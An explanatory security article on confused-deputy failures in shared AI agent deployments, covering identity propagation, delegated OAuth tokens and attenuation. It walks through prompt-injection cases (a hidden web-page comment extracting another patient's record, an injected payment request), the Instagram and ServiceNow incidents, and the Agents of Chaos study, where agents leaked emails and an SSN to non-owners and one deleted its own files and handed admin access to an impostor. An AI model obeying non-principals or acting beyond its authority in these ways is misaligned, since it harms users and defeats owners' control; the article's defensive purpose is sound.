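# Principal, tenant and audit identity in shared AI agent deployments: preventing confused-deputy access

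## The confused deputy problem and the parties in a shared agent deployment

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of a party who is not entitled to the result. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, used the term in 1988 for a compiler that overwrote a company's billing records on a customer's instruction. The same failure now occurs in AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses each action, such as querying a database or sending an email, and other software carries it out. One agent often serves many people, and its operator cannot know in advance who will ask for what, so the operator tends to give it credentials broad enough for everyone. A separate mechanism must then determine which answers each person may receive, because the agent's credentials no longer do.

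### The parties

For example, a software company might run an invoice agent for two firms, North and South. Each firm is a tenant, a customer organisation whose data must stay separate from other customers' data on the same system. Ana works for North and Carla for South. Ben is an outside accountant who keeps both firms' books, and today he is working on North's. His entitlement, meaning everything he is permitted to reach, spans both tenants, but his working tenant, the one his current task concerns, is only North. The agent runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. This service account can read both firms' ledgers.

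All of these people, firms and programs are principals, parties to whom authority or responsibility can be assigned. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the principals behind an agent's action in five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the downstream services. The requester is the principal whose request the agent is carrying out at a given moment. The requester may be Ana at nine o'clock and Carla a minute later, while the program and its service account stay the same.

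Authentication establishes who a principal is, and authorization decides whether that principal may do a particular thing. In agent systems, the ledger can easily authenticate its caller without establishing whether the user behind the request is authorized, because the credential it receives usually belongs to the agent. This is typically an access token, a short-lived credential that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. The invoice agent's token proves to the ledger that the service account is calling, but it contains no information about Ana.

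A tool server sits between the agent and the ledgers. It is a program that offers functions, such as "list invoices", for a model to call. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside data and software. The MCP specification distinguishes the host, which is the application containing the model, the client, which is a connector inside the host, and the server, which supplies the tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* quotes Zoom on the servers it has built to bring meeting content into AI platforms. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model writes the arguments of each call. If "list invoices" takes a firm's name as an argument, the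 model fills in the name based on all the text it has been given, including documents that outsiders wrote.

That makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it so that the model follows that person's instructions instead of the requester's. A supplier might hide such text in a PDF invoice.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX, and customers ran it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT. They could also name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program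 write to files in its own directory.

Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system did so because the compiler had its license, and debugging text replaced the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

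Hardy explains why the obvious repairs all fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because that part of the code predates the name and a person with proper access to the directory might want output in it. A special check for BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed and would need revision whenever a new one appeared. Hardy observes that the code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the compiler received its license.

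He traces the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer lent it the right to write the customer's own files, and Tymshare gave it the right to write in SYSX. The compiler was meant to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one when it asked to open a file. The operating system accepted any authority that permitted the request. Tymshare's first patch was a new system call that let a program "switch hats" and declare which authority it was using. This would have saved the billing file, but some programs soon proved to need more than two authorities, and programs could also have authority over things other than files.

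Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and permit the holder to use it. The compiler would start with a capability to the statistics file and use it for statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability to the chosen file instead of a file name. Someone with no right to write to BILL would have no capability to it to hand over, and typing "(SYSX)BILL" would achieve nothing because the compiler would no longer turn names into files. Unix file descriptors, the numbers by which a running program refers to its open files, are similar to capabilities. In the version of the story told in UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file itself and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

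According to Miller, Yee and Shapiro in *Capability Myths Demolished*, the general fault is that the operating system received the name of the resource from the customer and the permission to use it separately, from Tymshare. They also insist that the problem was the purpose for which the compiler used its access, not the access itself. A narrower license covering only STAT would have kept BILL safe, but Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too. A customer could still have named the statistics file and ruined it. Narrower permissions reduce the damage a deputy can do, but they cannot remove the access it needs for its proper work.

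With capabilities, Ana would hand the invoice agent a reference to North's ledger, the only one she has. Ben has references to both ledgers and would hand over only North's. But Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved a limit of this approach in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. In their small formal language, capabilities defeat an attacker who supplies the reference to the target, as in the compiler case, but not one who influences only the value that the deputy writes to a target it already has a reference to. The simplest example is a privileged program that copies the contents of a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. An invoice agent with a proper capability to North's ledger does much the same whenever it copies a supplier's bank details from an incoming invoice into that ledger. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions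 under which capabilities do suffice, but conceded that these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Gallo (2026) adds in *Proof-of-Continuity* that passing a capability with a request solves the problem only for that step. If a program keeps the capability and later uses it for someone else's request, the only check is again whether the program holds the permission. The remedy is also hardly used. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no agent framework that enforces the capability discipline all the way from the human user to the tool.

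### A formal condition and three failures

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the confused deputy into symbols for agents. Let R be the set of permitted accesses, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. An action by which the agent accesses a target is a confused deputy failure when

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. Their example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, the agent may, for administrative work, and the agent runs the query.

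Gallo's version has four clauses: the user lacks the privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege because of that request. Making the last clause explicit is useful in a shared deployment. It is fine for the invoice agent to back up South's ledger at night while Ana has a session open, because none of her requests caused the read.

Read literally, however, both versions also cover intended behavior. When a customer ran Hardy's compiler, it wrote to STAT as Tymshare wanted, even though the customer had no right to write there. Gallo counts the operations a person may cause, as well as those they may perform directly, among that person's privileges. Rajani and colleagues let the programmer mark where a deputy deliberately acts on another's behalf. Both approaches require someone to decide what each person may cause through the agent, and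 a list of who may open which file does not contain that decision.

The failure in Ana's case meets the condition without that difficulty. She asks which invoices are more than thirty days overdue. The tool server runs the query under the service account with no tenant filter, so the list it returns includes South's customers and what they owe. Ana isn't allowed to read South's ledger, but the agent is, and her question caused it to do so.

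Ben is preparing North's accounts and asks the agent for everything outstanding with a paper merchant that supplies both North and South. The agent reads both firms' ledgers and adds up the amounts. This failure does not meet the condition, because Ben is entitled to South's ledger and the first half is therefore false. Any check of his entitlement passes. Baig and colleagues describe this situation for agents whose credential spans several tenants, as is common when one administrator looks after many customers. The service validates the request correctly and allows the cross-tenant read.

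Such a check leaves out the assignment. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes technical permission, which covers anything the platform will not stop, from authorization. An engineer who can restart another team's service, and does so unasked, has caused an incident even though nothing blocked the restart. Permissions are coarse and slow to change, whereas assignments may change by the hour. Ben will be working on South's accounts tomorrow, and nobody is going to rewrite his access rights every morning. Siu and colleagues would classify his case as "capability misuse", an action that the agent has permission to take but that does not serve the task, though they add that their framework concerns one agent acting for one user and does not fully address several principals. North's accounts now contain South's figures, so anyone at North who opens them receives data they have no right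 to.

In the third failure, all access is authorized but the audit log names the wrong person. Carla asks the agent to write off a disputed invoice in South's ledger, which she is allowed to do. The agent's software stored Ana's name as the requester when it opened the session for her, and has not updated it. The agent makes the write-off correctly but logs it under Ana's name. The formal condition does not cover this failure, because Carla was entitled to the result, but South's records now show an employee of another firm altering its books and do not mention Carla.

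### Three causes, two of which need no attacker

What happened to Ana and Ben was caused by excess authority, because the agent could reach more than the request warranted. Carla's log entry was caused by wrong attribution, in which software ties a request or an action to the wrong principal. *Permitted but Unauthorized* describes a milder form, where the log records that the agent crossed into someone else's resources but doesn't name anyone behind the action.

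The two causes can combine if the stale name feeds an access check as well as the log. The software then checks Carla's next request against Ana's rights, so it would deny her South's ledger and let her open North's. The agent is a confused deputy even though the check works as its programmer intended. Audit records, the entries in which trusted software identifies who caused an action, have the same weakness as access checks because both depend on having the right requester.

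None of this required an attacker. Ana asked an ordinary question about overdue invoices, Ben asked about a supplier, and Carla did her job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem between two agents, where one lacks a permission and asks another that has it, and the second accepts the request as authorized. According to that framework, the problem also occurs outside AI, but language models are especially prone to it because their training does not generally teach them to question a user's authority.

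Prompt injection is a third cause, and much writing on agents treats it as the only one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), for instance, defines the confused deputy as an agent manipulated "via injected content" into serving an attacker's goal. That definition excludes Ana's case, which a team testing only for injection would miss.

In a demonstration, the security company Quarkslab tested the effects of model instructions and tool-level checks separately. Its staff built a medical assistant with a tool that fetched a patient's history by patient number, and logged in as patient 1. Asking for another patient's history was enough to get it. They then added a sentence to the model's standing instructions that limited it to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But when they gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study with a hidden comment asking for all data on patient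 2, it returned the record. Finally, they restored the weak instructions and changed the tool to compare the requested number with the logged-in user, and the injection no longer worked.

It is a single home-made application running a small model from 2024, so it does not show how often deployed products fail this way. It is convincing about the cause, because the tool's missing check played a part in both successful attacks, while injection was used in only one. Still, the fix suits Ana's case better than the others. Checking requests against the logged-in user's entitlement would let Ben's query through, and if the session still held Ana's name, Carla's request would be checked against Ana's entitlement instead of Carla's.

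Prompt injection also makes the formal condition hard to apply, because the result depends on who counts as the user. Suppose a hidden line in a supplier's invoice makes the agent email North's ledger to the supplier while it is working for Ana. The condition does not hold if Ana is the user, since she may read North's ledger, but it does hold if the supplier is. Siu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining prompt injection separately, as a case where an unauthenticated source directs an action that does not serve the user's task. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a type of confused deputy in which the agent acts on outside content with the user's authority. Their reading seems closer to Hardy's point that a deputy must know on whose behalf it is acting, but the separate definition is more useful for choosing defences, because a missing tenant filter and a hidden instruction require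 different fixes.

### How an agent differs from the compiler

Surapani and colleagues name three differences between agents and the classical case. The first is that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. Hardy's compiler, given the same command, opened the same file every time. Finding the fault in advance would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, a tedious but finite task. The invoice agent, by contrast, may add a tenant filter to Ana's query on Monday and omit it on Tuesday. Baig and colleagues, who call such a program a "stochastic deputy", note that a run of successful tests can bound the agent's error rate but cannot show that it will never err.

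Authority in an agent system also passes through a chain of people, operators, runtimes, sub-agents and services. Hardy's case had one compiler, two sources of authority and one operating system that saw every request to open a file. Surapani and colleagues describe an attack that could also arrive in North's inbox. A user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool executes the payment. The service at the end can authenticate its caller, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the payment or that the user had asked only for a summary. Each request looked proper given the information available to the component handling it. A "switch hats" call would not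 help much here, because the information about whose authority to use has been lost by the time the request reaches the payment service.

The last difference is that the hostile request arrives as content, inside a document, an email or a tool's response. Tymshare's customer also did the damage with data, a file name, but the compiler never treated that name as a command. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from everything before it, and that this process doesn't distinguish instructions from data. He concludes that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and defenders can only reduce the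 likelihood and impact of an attack.

This claim is about the model, and it is compatible with Quarkslab's result, where the tool refused the read even though the model was as confusable as before. David C also recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule is hard to follow strictly for an invoice agent, because North uses the agent to read suppliers' invoices and post them to its ledger, where suppliers have no right to post entries.

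## Establishing who is asking

Access checks and audit records depend on identifying the requester correctly, which the model cannot do. It receives text, and a line reading "this is Carla" looks the same whoever typed it. Software outside the model has to identify the requester before the message reaches the agent and keep that identity attached to the message for as long as any work depends on it.

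### From sign-in to session

Suppose Ana opens the invoice agent in her browser and asks about overdue invoices. *From an Entra Sign-In to an Agent Session* (Stevens, 2026) traces the path of such a message when the company uses Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations. When Ana signs in, Entra gives the web page a signed access token, which the page sends with every message. The backend, a server program between the page and the agent, checks that Entra signed the token, that it has not expired, and that it is meant for this application (the token's "audience"). The backend then builds a user ID from two identifiers in the token, one for Ana's organisation and one for her account in its directory. Unlike an email address, this pair stays the same when she changes her name.

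Next, the backend opens a session with the agent under that ID and records Ana as the session's owner. For each later message, it repeats the token checks and compares the sender with the recorded owner. If Carla obtained the session number and sent a message to that session with her own valid token, the backend would refuse it.

The agent receives only the ID that the backend passes on, not the token. Any other program that can call the agent could supply any ID. In the design Stevens describes, only the cloud platform's access rules prevent other programs from calling the agent, and many more roles allowed such calls than Stevens had expected.

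Identity headers have the same weakness. Many companies put a gateway in front of their services. The gateway checks the token and then adds a header, a labelled line at the top of a web request, that names the user. The services trust this header. But a client can write the same header into its own request, and if the gateway lets it through, Carla's message may arrive marked as Ana's. The gateway has to delete every identity header that comes from outside before it writes its own, and the services have to refuse connections that bypass the gateway. A user ID in the body of a request, or one that the model writes into a tool call, is no more trustworthy than a header written by the client.

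If Ana writes from a chat service such as Slack or Teams, the backend must also find out which entry in North's directory is hers, because the chat service can only confirm which of its own accounts sent the message. A sound way to connect the two accounts is to have Ana sign in to the directory once, through a link sent to her chat account, and to store the pair of account IDs. Matching the accounts by email address is quicker but much less safe.

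A session may also stay open after Ana has left her desk. Before a high-risk action, such as changing a supplier's bank details, the backend can pause and send her back to the sign-in service to prove her identity again. Stevens uses this "step-up" sign-in for approvals. A "yes" typed into the chat would not be enough, because anyone at her keyboard could type it.

### Claims and proofs

Some identifiers only state who somebody is, and others give a reason to believe it.

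| What the software receives | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Display name | Nothing, since the sender can usually change it at will |
| Username or email address | Which account the sender means; anyone who knows it can type it |
| Permanent account number, typed by the sender | No more than an email address does |
| Permanent account number, reported by the chat service | Which chat account sent the message |
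| Code returned from a mailbox or phone | That the sender controls that mailbox or phone |
| Valid signed token | That the sign-in service authenticated this person for this application |

The first three rows are claims and the others are proofs, but each proof establishes only a particular fact. For example, a code returned from a mailbox proves something about an account only if the account's owner had already registered that mailbox.

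### The Instagram takeovers

Meta's AI support assistant acted on a mailbox that the account's owner had not registered. Meta (2026) began rolling out the assistant widely on Facebook and Instagram in March, announcing that it could carry out requests itself, including resetting passwords and changing profile settings. These abilities came to Facebook first, with Instagram to follow. Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's product page also lists changing contact information and helping users regain access to their accounts. The assistant could therefore take powerful actions for people who were locked out and so had not yet proved who they were.

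Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in Instagram's account recovery process. A locked-out user could ask the recovery tool to email a password reset link. The system should have compared the address the person gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Instead, it sent the link to the new address. Strangers could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

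The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and give 17 April as the start of the breach and 31 May as the date of its discovery. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) tells users that intruders may also have reached connected Facebook and Threads accounts. In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 users without a second factor whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It called this an upper bound because some of the people logging in may have been the owners. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, 20,225 is also an upper bound on the number of people whose accounts outsiders entered. It would exclude people whose passwords strangers reset but whose second factor blocked the login.

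Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hijackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant, and said they had also taken short account names with a high resale value. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* draws on the security blog The CyberSec Guru, which found mentions of the method on Telegram from late March, about three weeks before the start date Meta gave. The Decoder also reports that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, which is probably wrong. Meta's letter contradicts it, and the hackers, who had no reason to make Instagram look safer than it was, told Krebs on Security that their method failed on accounts with a second factor.

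Meta maintained in its letter that the tool "worked properly" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", a distinction that matters for the diagnosis. The Decoder calls the incident both a confused deputy attack and, at its core, a prompt injection. The first label fits, since strangers with no right to reset a password got a system that had that right to do it for them. Prompt injection fits badly, because the attackers made the request themselves rather than hiding instructions in someone else's, and asking a recovery tool for a reset link is ordinary. On Meta's account, even a model that nobody could manipulate would have passed the request on. The code that sends the link should have compared the addresses, which would also have protected a plain web form.

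Meta reports that it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected accounts pass a security check. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool.

### Account linking at ServiceNow

ServiceNow's software, which many large companies use for IT support and other internal services, had a flaw that accepted an email address in place of a login. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside services such as Slack. On 12 January 2026, ServiceNow reported that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. Its description appears in *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws. ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, and NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* lists no independent score.

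Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found the flaw, which the company traces to the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. An outside service identified itself with a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. The software then matched the sender to a ServiceNow account by email address alone. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's address could send messages as that administrator. Even a well-kept secret would have identified only the service, yet the software accepted any email address sent with it as the sender's own.

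Costello considers the impersonation fairly harmless by itself, since it mainly allowed one-way messages to support staff. The AI agents made it serious because one that came with the product could create records in any table. In Costello's demonstration, that agent created a new account and gave it administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but the attacker could send approval through the same unverified channel without seeing the question. Requiring a step-up sign-in at that point would have stopped the attack, because the attacker could not have signed in as the administrator.

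Permission checks did not help, because the software compared each action with the administrator's rights, and the administrator was allowed to perform every one. An audit record based on the same identity would also have attributed the actions to the administrator.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the powerful agent. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow customers, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet discovered, but that ranking is based on a demonstration, whereas people lost their accounts through the Instagram flaw. Its advice to require a second factor when linking a chat user to an account is still sound. AppOmni warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that makes the link must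 also perform the check.

### Several people in one channel

In a group channel, the software may know who sent each message but lose that information before the agent acts. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual chat format has a single "user" role. When several people write, the software puts their names into the text under that one role, and the model has to tell them apart. They tested 26 models with simulated users and three ways of marking the speaker. In one task, the model had to guard confidential data, such as salaries, while some users falsely claimed to be authorized. Privacy violations increased as conversations went on. These results apply to models that must enforce the access rules themselves, and they are a good reason not to rely on the model for enforcement.

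*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) formally separates permission to send messages from the right to approve actions and from access to tools. One graph records which agents can message which others. For each protected action, such as a payment, a separate list gives the sets of credential holders whose joint approval is enough. By the same logic, Carla's membership of a channel does not establish what she may have the agent do there.

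In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents that had to work out such differences for themselves. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine with command-line access, an email account and access to a Discord chat server where other people could also write to it. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The agents' instructions identified the owner, but otherwise the agents had to rely on the conversation alone.

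The agents obeyed many people who were not their owners. Two agents listed and moved files for a researcher who gave no clear reason. Another agent, Ash, gave a list of 124 emails to a non-owner who said the matter was urgent, and then gave him the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. A fourth agent refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

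One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no earlier messages to compare with. Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email a defamatory message to its entire mailing list. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions as a partial remedy. Comparing the IDs in code would be better, because the comparison would run on every message in every channel.

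The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, which Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate. The participants chose their own attacks, the record omits some failed attempts, and several people tried to impersonate the owner before anyone succeeded. The two models ran on separate servers with different owners, so the cases don't allow a fair comparison of the models. No agent had a sender check in code, so the study doesn't show how much of the damage such a check would have prevented.

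In a private chat, one requester per session is enough, since the backend can reject everyone but the session's owner. In a group channel, the same rule would block everyone except the first speaker. A tempting shortcut is to let the others write while the session keeps its original owner.

Suppose North and South share a channel with the invoice agent while they arrange a joint delivery from the paper merchant. Ana asks for a list of North's unpaid invoices from the merchant. Before the agent has finished, Carla adds, "Put in what North paid last year, and add South's invoices." If the session belongs to Ana, the software reads North's payment history for Carla, refuses to give her South's invoices and logs both attempts under Ana's name. This is the same result as with the stale name in Carla's write-off.

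When each message has one requester, the software checks Carla's additions against her rights, allowing South's invoices and blocking North's payment history. But the agent may produce a single query from both messages, and the software can't rely on the model to attribute each part of the query to the right person. A cautious rule would require everyone whose message is in the context to have the right to the data. This would block even Ana's original list, because Carla isn't allowed to read North's ledger.

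A more practical design runs the two requests separately, each with only its own requester's messages and rights, and treats Carla's change to Ana's task as a proposal. If Ana adopts the change in her own message, she becomes the requester for that part as well. Her agreement settles only whether the agent may read the data for her. The system must separately check whether Carla may see the answer in the channel and what the agent may keep in the group's shared memory. Every queue and background job must also pass along the sender's identity with the request, so this design takes more work than storing a single name with the session.

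### People who have lost their credentials

Strict checks also shut out rightful owners, whom Meta had been trying to help. Krebs on Security quotes The CyberSec Guru complaining that recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that, with the help of AI, the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 percent that year in the United States and Canada.

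In a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, posing as their owner and saying that someone had stolen the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to cooperate, but they confirmed their decision by messaging the owner's Discord account, and a thief in control of that account would have given the same reassuring answer. They also rejected every other form of proof offered, so a real owner whose accounts had been stolen could not have regained control.

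The solution is to remove account recovery from the agent's ordinary authority. A support agent can explain the procedure and open a case for a named account, while a separate recovery service decides where the reset link goes. That service uses only a mailbox or device that the owner registered earlier, not a new address given in the conversation. The Decoder found that this check was missing at Meta. If someone has lost access to the registered mailbox and device as well, a person reviews the case, and the service notifies the old addresses and waits before handing over the account, so the rightful owner has time to object.

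The slower route of checking identity can fail too. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, reports that some attackers passed Instagram's automated identity check with selfie videos they had generated from the victim's public photos. Recovering one credential should therefore leave the others in force. On Instagram, resetting the password did not turn off two-factor authentication, which kept the attackers out of accounts that had it enabled.

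The problem is smaller for the invoice agent. If Ana loses her phone, North's IT department can confirm who she is and renew her login without involving the agent. A public service with millions of users has no such department, and its manual reviews may take days while a hijacker uses the account. The service could require less evidence to freeze an account than to hand it over, since a freeze is easy to undo. But then strangers could lock people out of their accounts by reporting them stolen, so the service would have to limit how often anyone can trigger a freeze and how long it lasts.

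## Recording on whose behalf the agent acts

After the backend has identified Ana, the agent has to fetch her invoices from the ledger service, which stores both firms' books. The ledger service was not involved in her sign-in, so it has to authorize the call using the credential sent with it. The agent could present Ana's own token, its service account's token, or a delegated token that names both Ana and the agent.

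### Three credentials for one request

| Credential | What the ledger service can check | What it can log |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's token | Ana's rights | Ana |
| Service account's token | The agent's rights | The agent |
| Delegated token | Ana's rights, the agent's rights, and whether this agent may act for her | Ana, through the agent |

Ana's token would have kept South's customers out of her list of overdue invoices, because she has no rights at South. But the ledger service could not have told the agent apart from Ana. *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging one token for another, calls this impersonation. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity while it represents someone else.

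If the agent forwards Ana's token, it can do everything she can, including writing off debts. A narrower token that still named only Ana would fix that, but the log would not show whether she or the agent had acted. Tobin South, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this as a common gap in current systems. The US standards agency NIST says in a blog post, *Back to the Future*, that people also create this gap when they run an agent on their own computer under their own account. A ledger service that checks the audience should also refuse Ana's token, because the sign-in service issued it for the invoice application.

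When the agent uses the service account's token, the ledger service can limit the agent's access but can't vary it by user. The backend can add a filter for Ana and record her name in its own log, but the ledger service can't verify either, and a bug in the backend can expose both firms' data. This credential suits work that isn't triggered by a user's request, such as nightly ledger backups.

A delegated token lets the ledger service reject the call if either Ana or the agent lacks the right. However, the token carries whatever requester identity the backend supplied, so if the session holds a stale name, the ledger service receives the wrong identity too. Carla's write-off would then fail, which is better than a false log entry because she would notice the failure.

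### Exchanging tokens

OAuth is a family of standards that let people authorize a program to use a service for them without giving it their password. An authorization server, often part of the sign-in service, issues the access tokens. RFC 8693 adds a way to exchange one token for another at that server.

For Ana's request, the backend sends the authorization server her access token as the "subject token", which identifies the person the agent will act for, and an "actor token", which identifies the invoice agent. The backend also specifies the service where the agent will use the new token and a scope, which is a list of permissions such as reading invoices. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides under its own policy whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can include a "may_act" entry naming a party allowed to act for her. If the server approves the request, it returns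 a new token for the ledger service. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts a minute.

The actor token is optional, and without it the result is impersonation. Even with it, the authorization server may issue a token that does not name both parties. The standard also allows deployments to let a program exchange tokens without authenticating itself. Jones and colleagues warn that without authentication, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

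Suppose the invoice agent gives the search to a ledger sub-agent. After a second exchange, the sub-agent's token might read:

```
{
  "iss": "north-sign-in",
  "aud": "ledger-service",
  "exp": 1796461260,
  "scope": "north:invoices:read",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ledger-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" (subject) is Ana. The outer "act" identifies the ledger sub-agent as the current actor. The "act" nested inside it identifies the invoice agent, which acted earlier. The "iss" field is the issuer, "aud" is the audience, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The issuer signs the token, so an agent that changed a name would invalidate the token.

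Under the standard, the ledger service may base access decisions only on the top-level entries and the current actor; earlier actors are informational. It can therefore refuse a request because Ana or the sub-agent lacks a right, but not because the request came through the invoice agent. If North no longer trusts the invoice agent, the authorization server has to refuse the second exchange. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed extension, explains that copying an earlier actor into a new token does not authenticate that actor. The ledger service can still log the whole chain of actors.

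Another company may also have an agent named "invoice-agent", so McGuinness would require each "act" entry to identify the system that assigned the name. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the agent's name in "client_id", which identifies a program registered with the authorization server. McGuinness objects that one registration may cover many agents. If North ran separate invoice and payroll agents under one registration, the ledger service would log the same client for both. "Act" is therefore the safer place for the name in a shared deployment.

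### Narrowing authority at each hop

Attenuation means that authority can only shrink as it passes from one holder to the next. Let U be the requester's rights, Aᵢ the rights of the i-th agent in the chain and Sᵢ the scope passed to that agent. Its authority for this request is then

E₀ = U, and Eᵢ = Eᵢ₋₁ ∩ Aᵢ ∩ Sᵢ,

where ∩ keeps only what all the sets have in common.

Suppose Ana asks the agent to email reminders to customers with overdue invoices, and the agent has the ledger sub-agent look up those customers. Below, N and S stand for North and South, and the actions are reading the ledger, posting entries, writing off debts and emailing customers.

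```
U  = {N-read, N-post, N-writeoff, N-email}
A1 = {N-read, N-post, N-email, S-read, S-post, S-email}
S1 = {N-read, N-email}
E1 = {N-read, N-email}

A2 = {N-read, N-post, S-read, S-post}
S2 = {N-read, N-post}
E2 = {N-read}
```

The first hop removes the rights to South's ledger because Ana does not have them, and the right to write off debts because the agent does not have it. Both Ana and the agent may post entries, but the task doesn't require posting, so S1 leaves that right out. The invoice agent then mistakenly includes posting in the scope it passes on, but this has no effect because E1 no longer contains that right.

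For Ben, U includes both ledgers. If the scope only says "read invoices", the intersection still gives him access to both, and South's figures end up in North's accounts again. Software outside the model has to set the scope, and the scope has to name North, the tenant Ben is working in.

RFC 8693 permits this narrowing but does not require it. A programmer can also request more access than intended, because the standard applies every requested scope to every requested service. For example, a request for "read" and "write" at the ledger and the mail service covers both scopes at both services, even if the agent only needs to read the ledger and write emails. Using a separate exchange for each service avoids this.

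Each exchange also requires a call to the authorization server. Macaroons and Biscuits, two other token formats, let a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Tobin South considers these formats better suited to loosely connected networks of agents, and token exchange better where one organisation controls policy centrally. For the agent that North and South share, token exchange seems preferable because central control makes revocation easier.

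### Dantuluri and Sundi's broker

In *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi of the security company VotalAI built and tested a program that enforces attenuation. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and considered four threats: the confused deputy (which they limit to cases caused by injection), a stolen token used from another machine, injected text that makes an agent use permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

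They first built a "default runtime" that passed one broad token to every agent and left access decisions to the model. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable given the design. They then ran a LangGraph workflow, with a scripted agent in place of a model, to see whether the tools executed forbidden calls. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they analysed the authorization rules in its July 2026 revision. The default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four threats. MCP did slightly better on stolen tokens because it ties each token to one server. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so these results show what developers have to add, rather than a bug.

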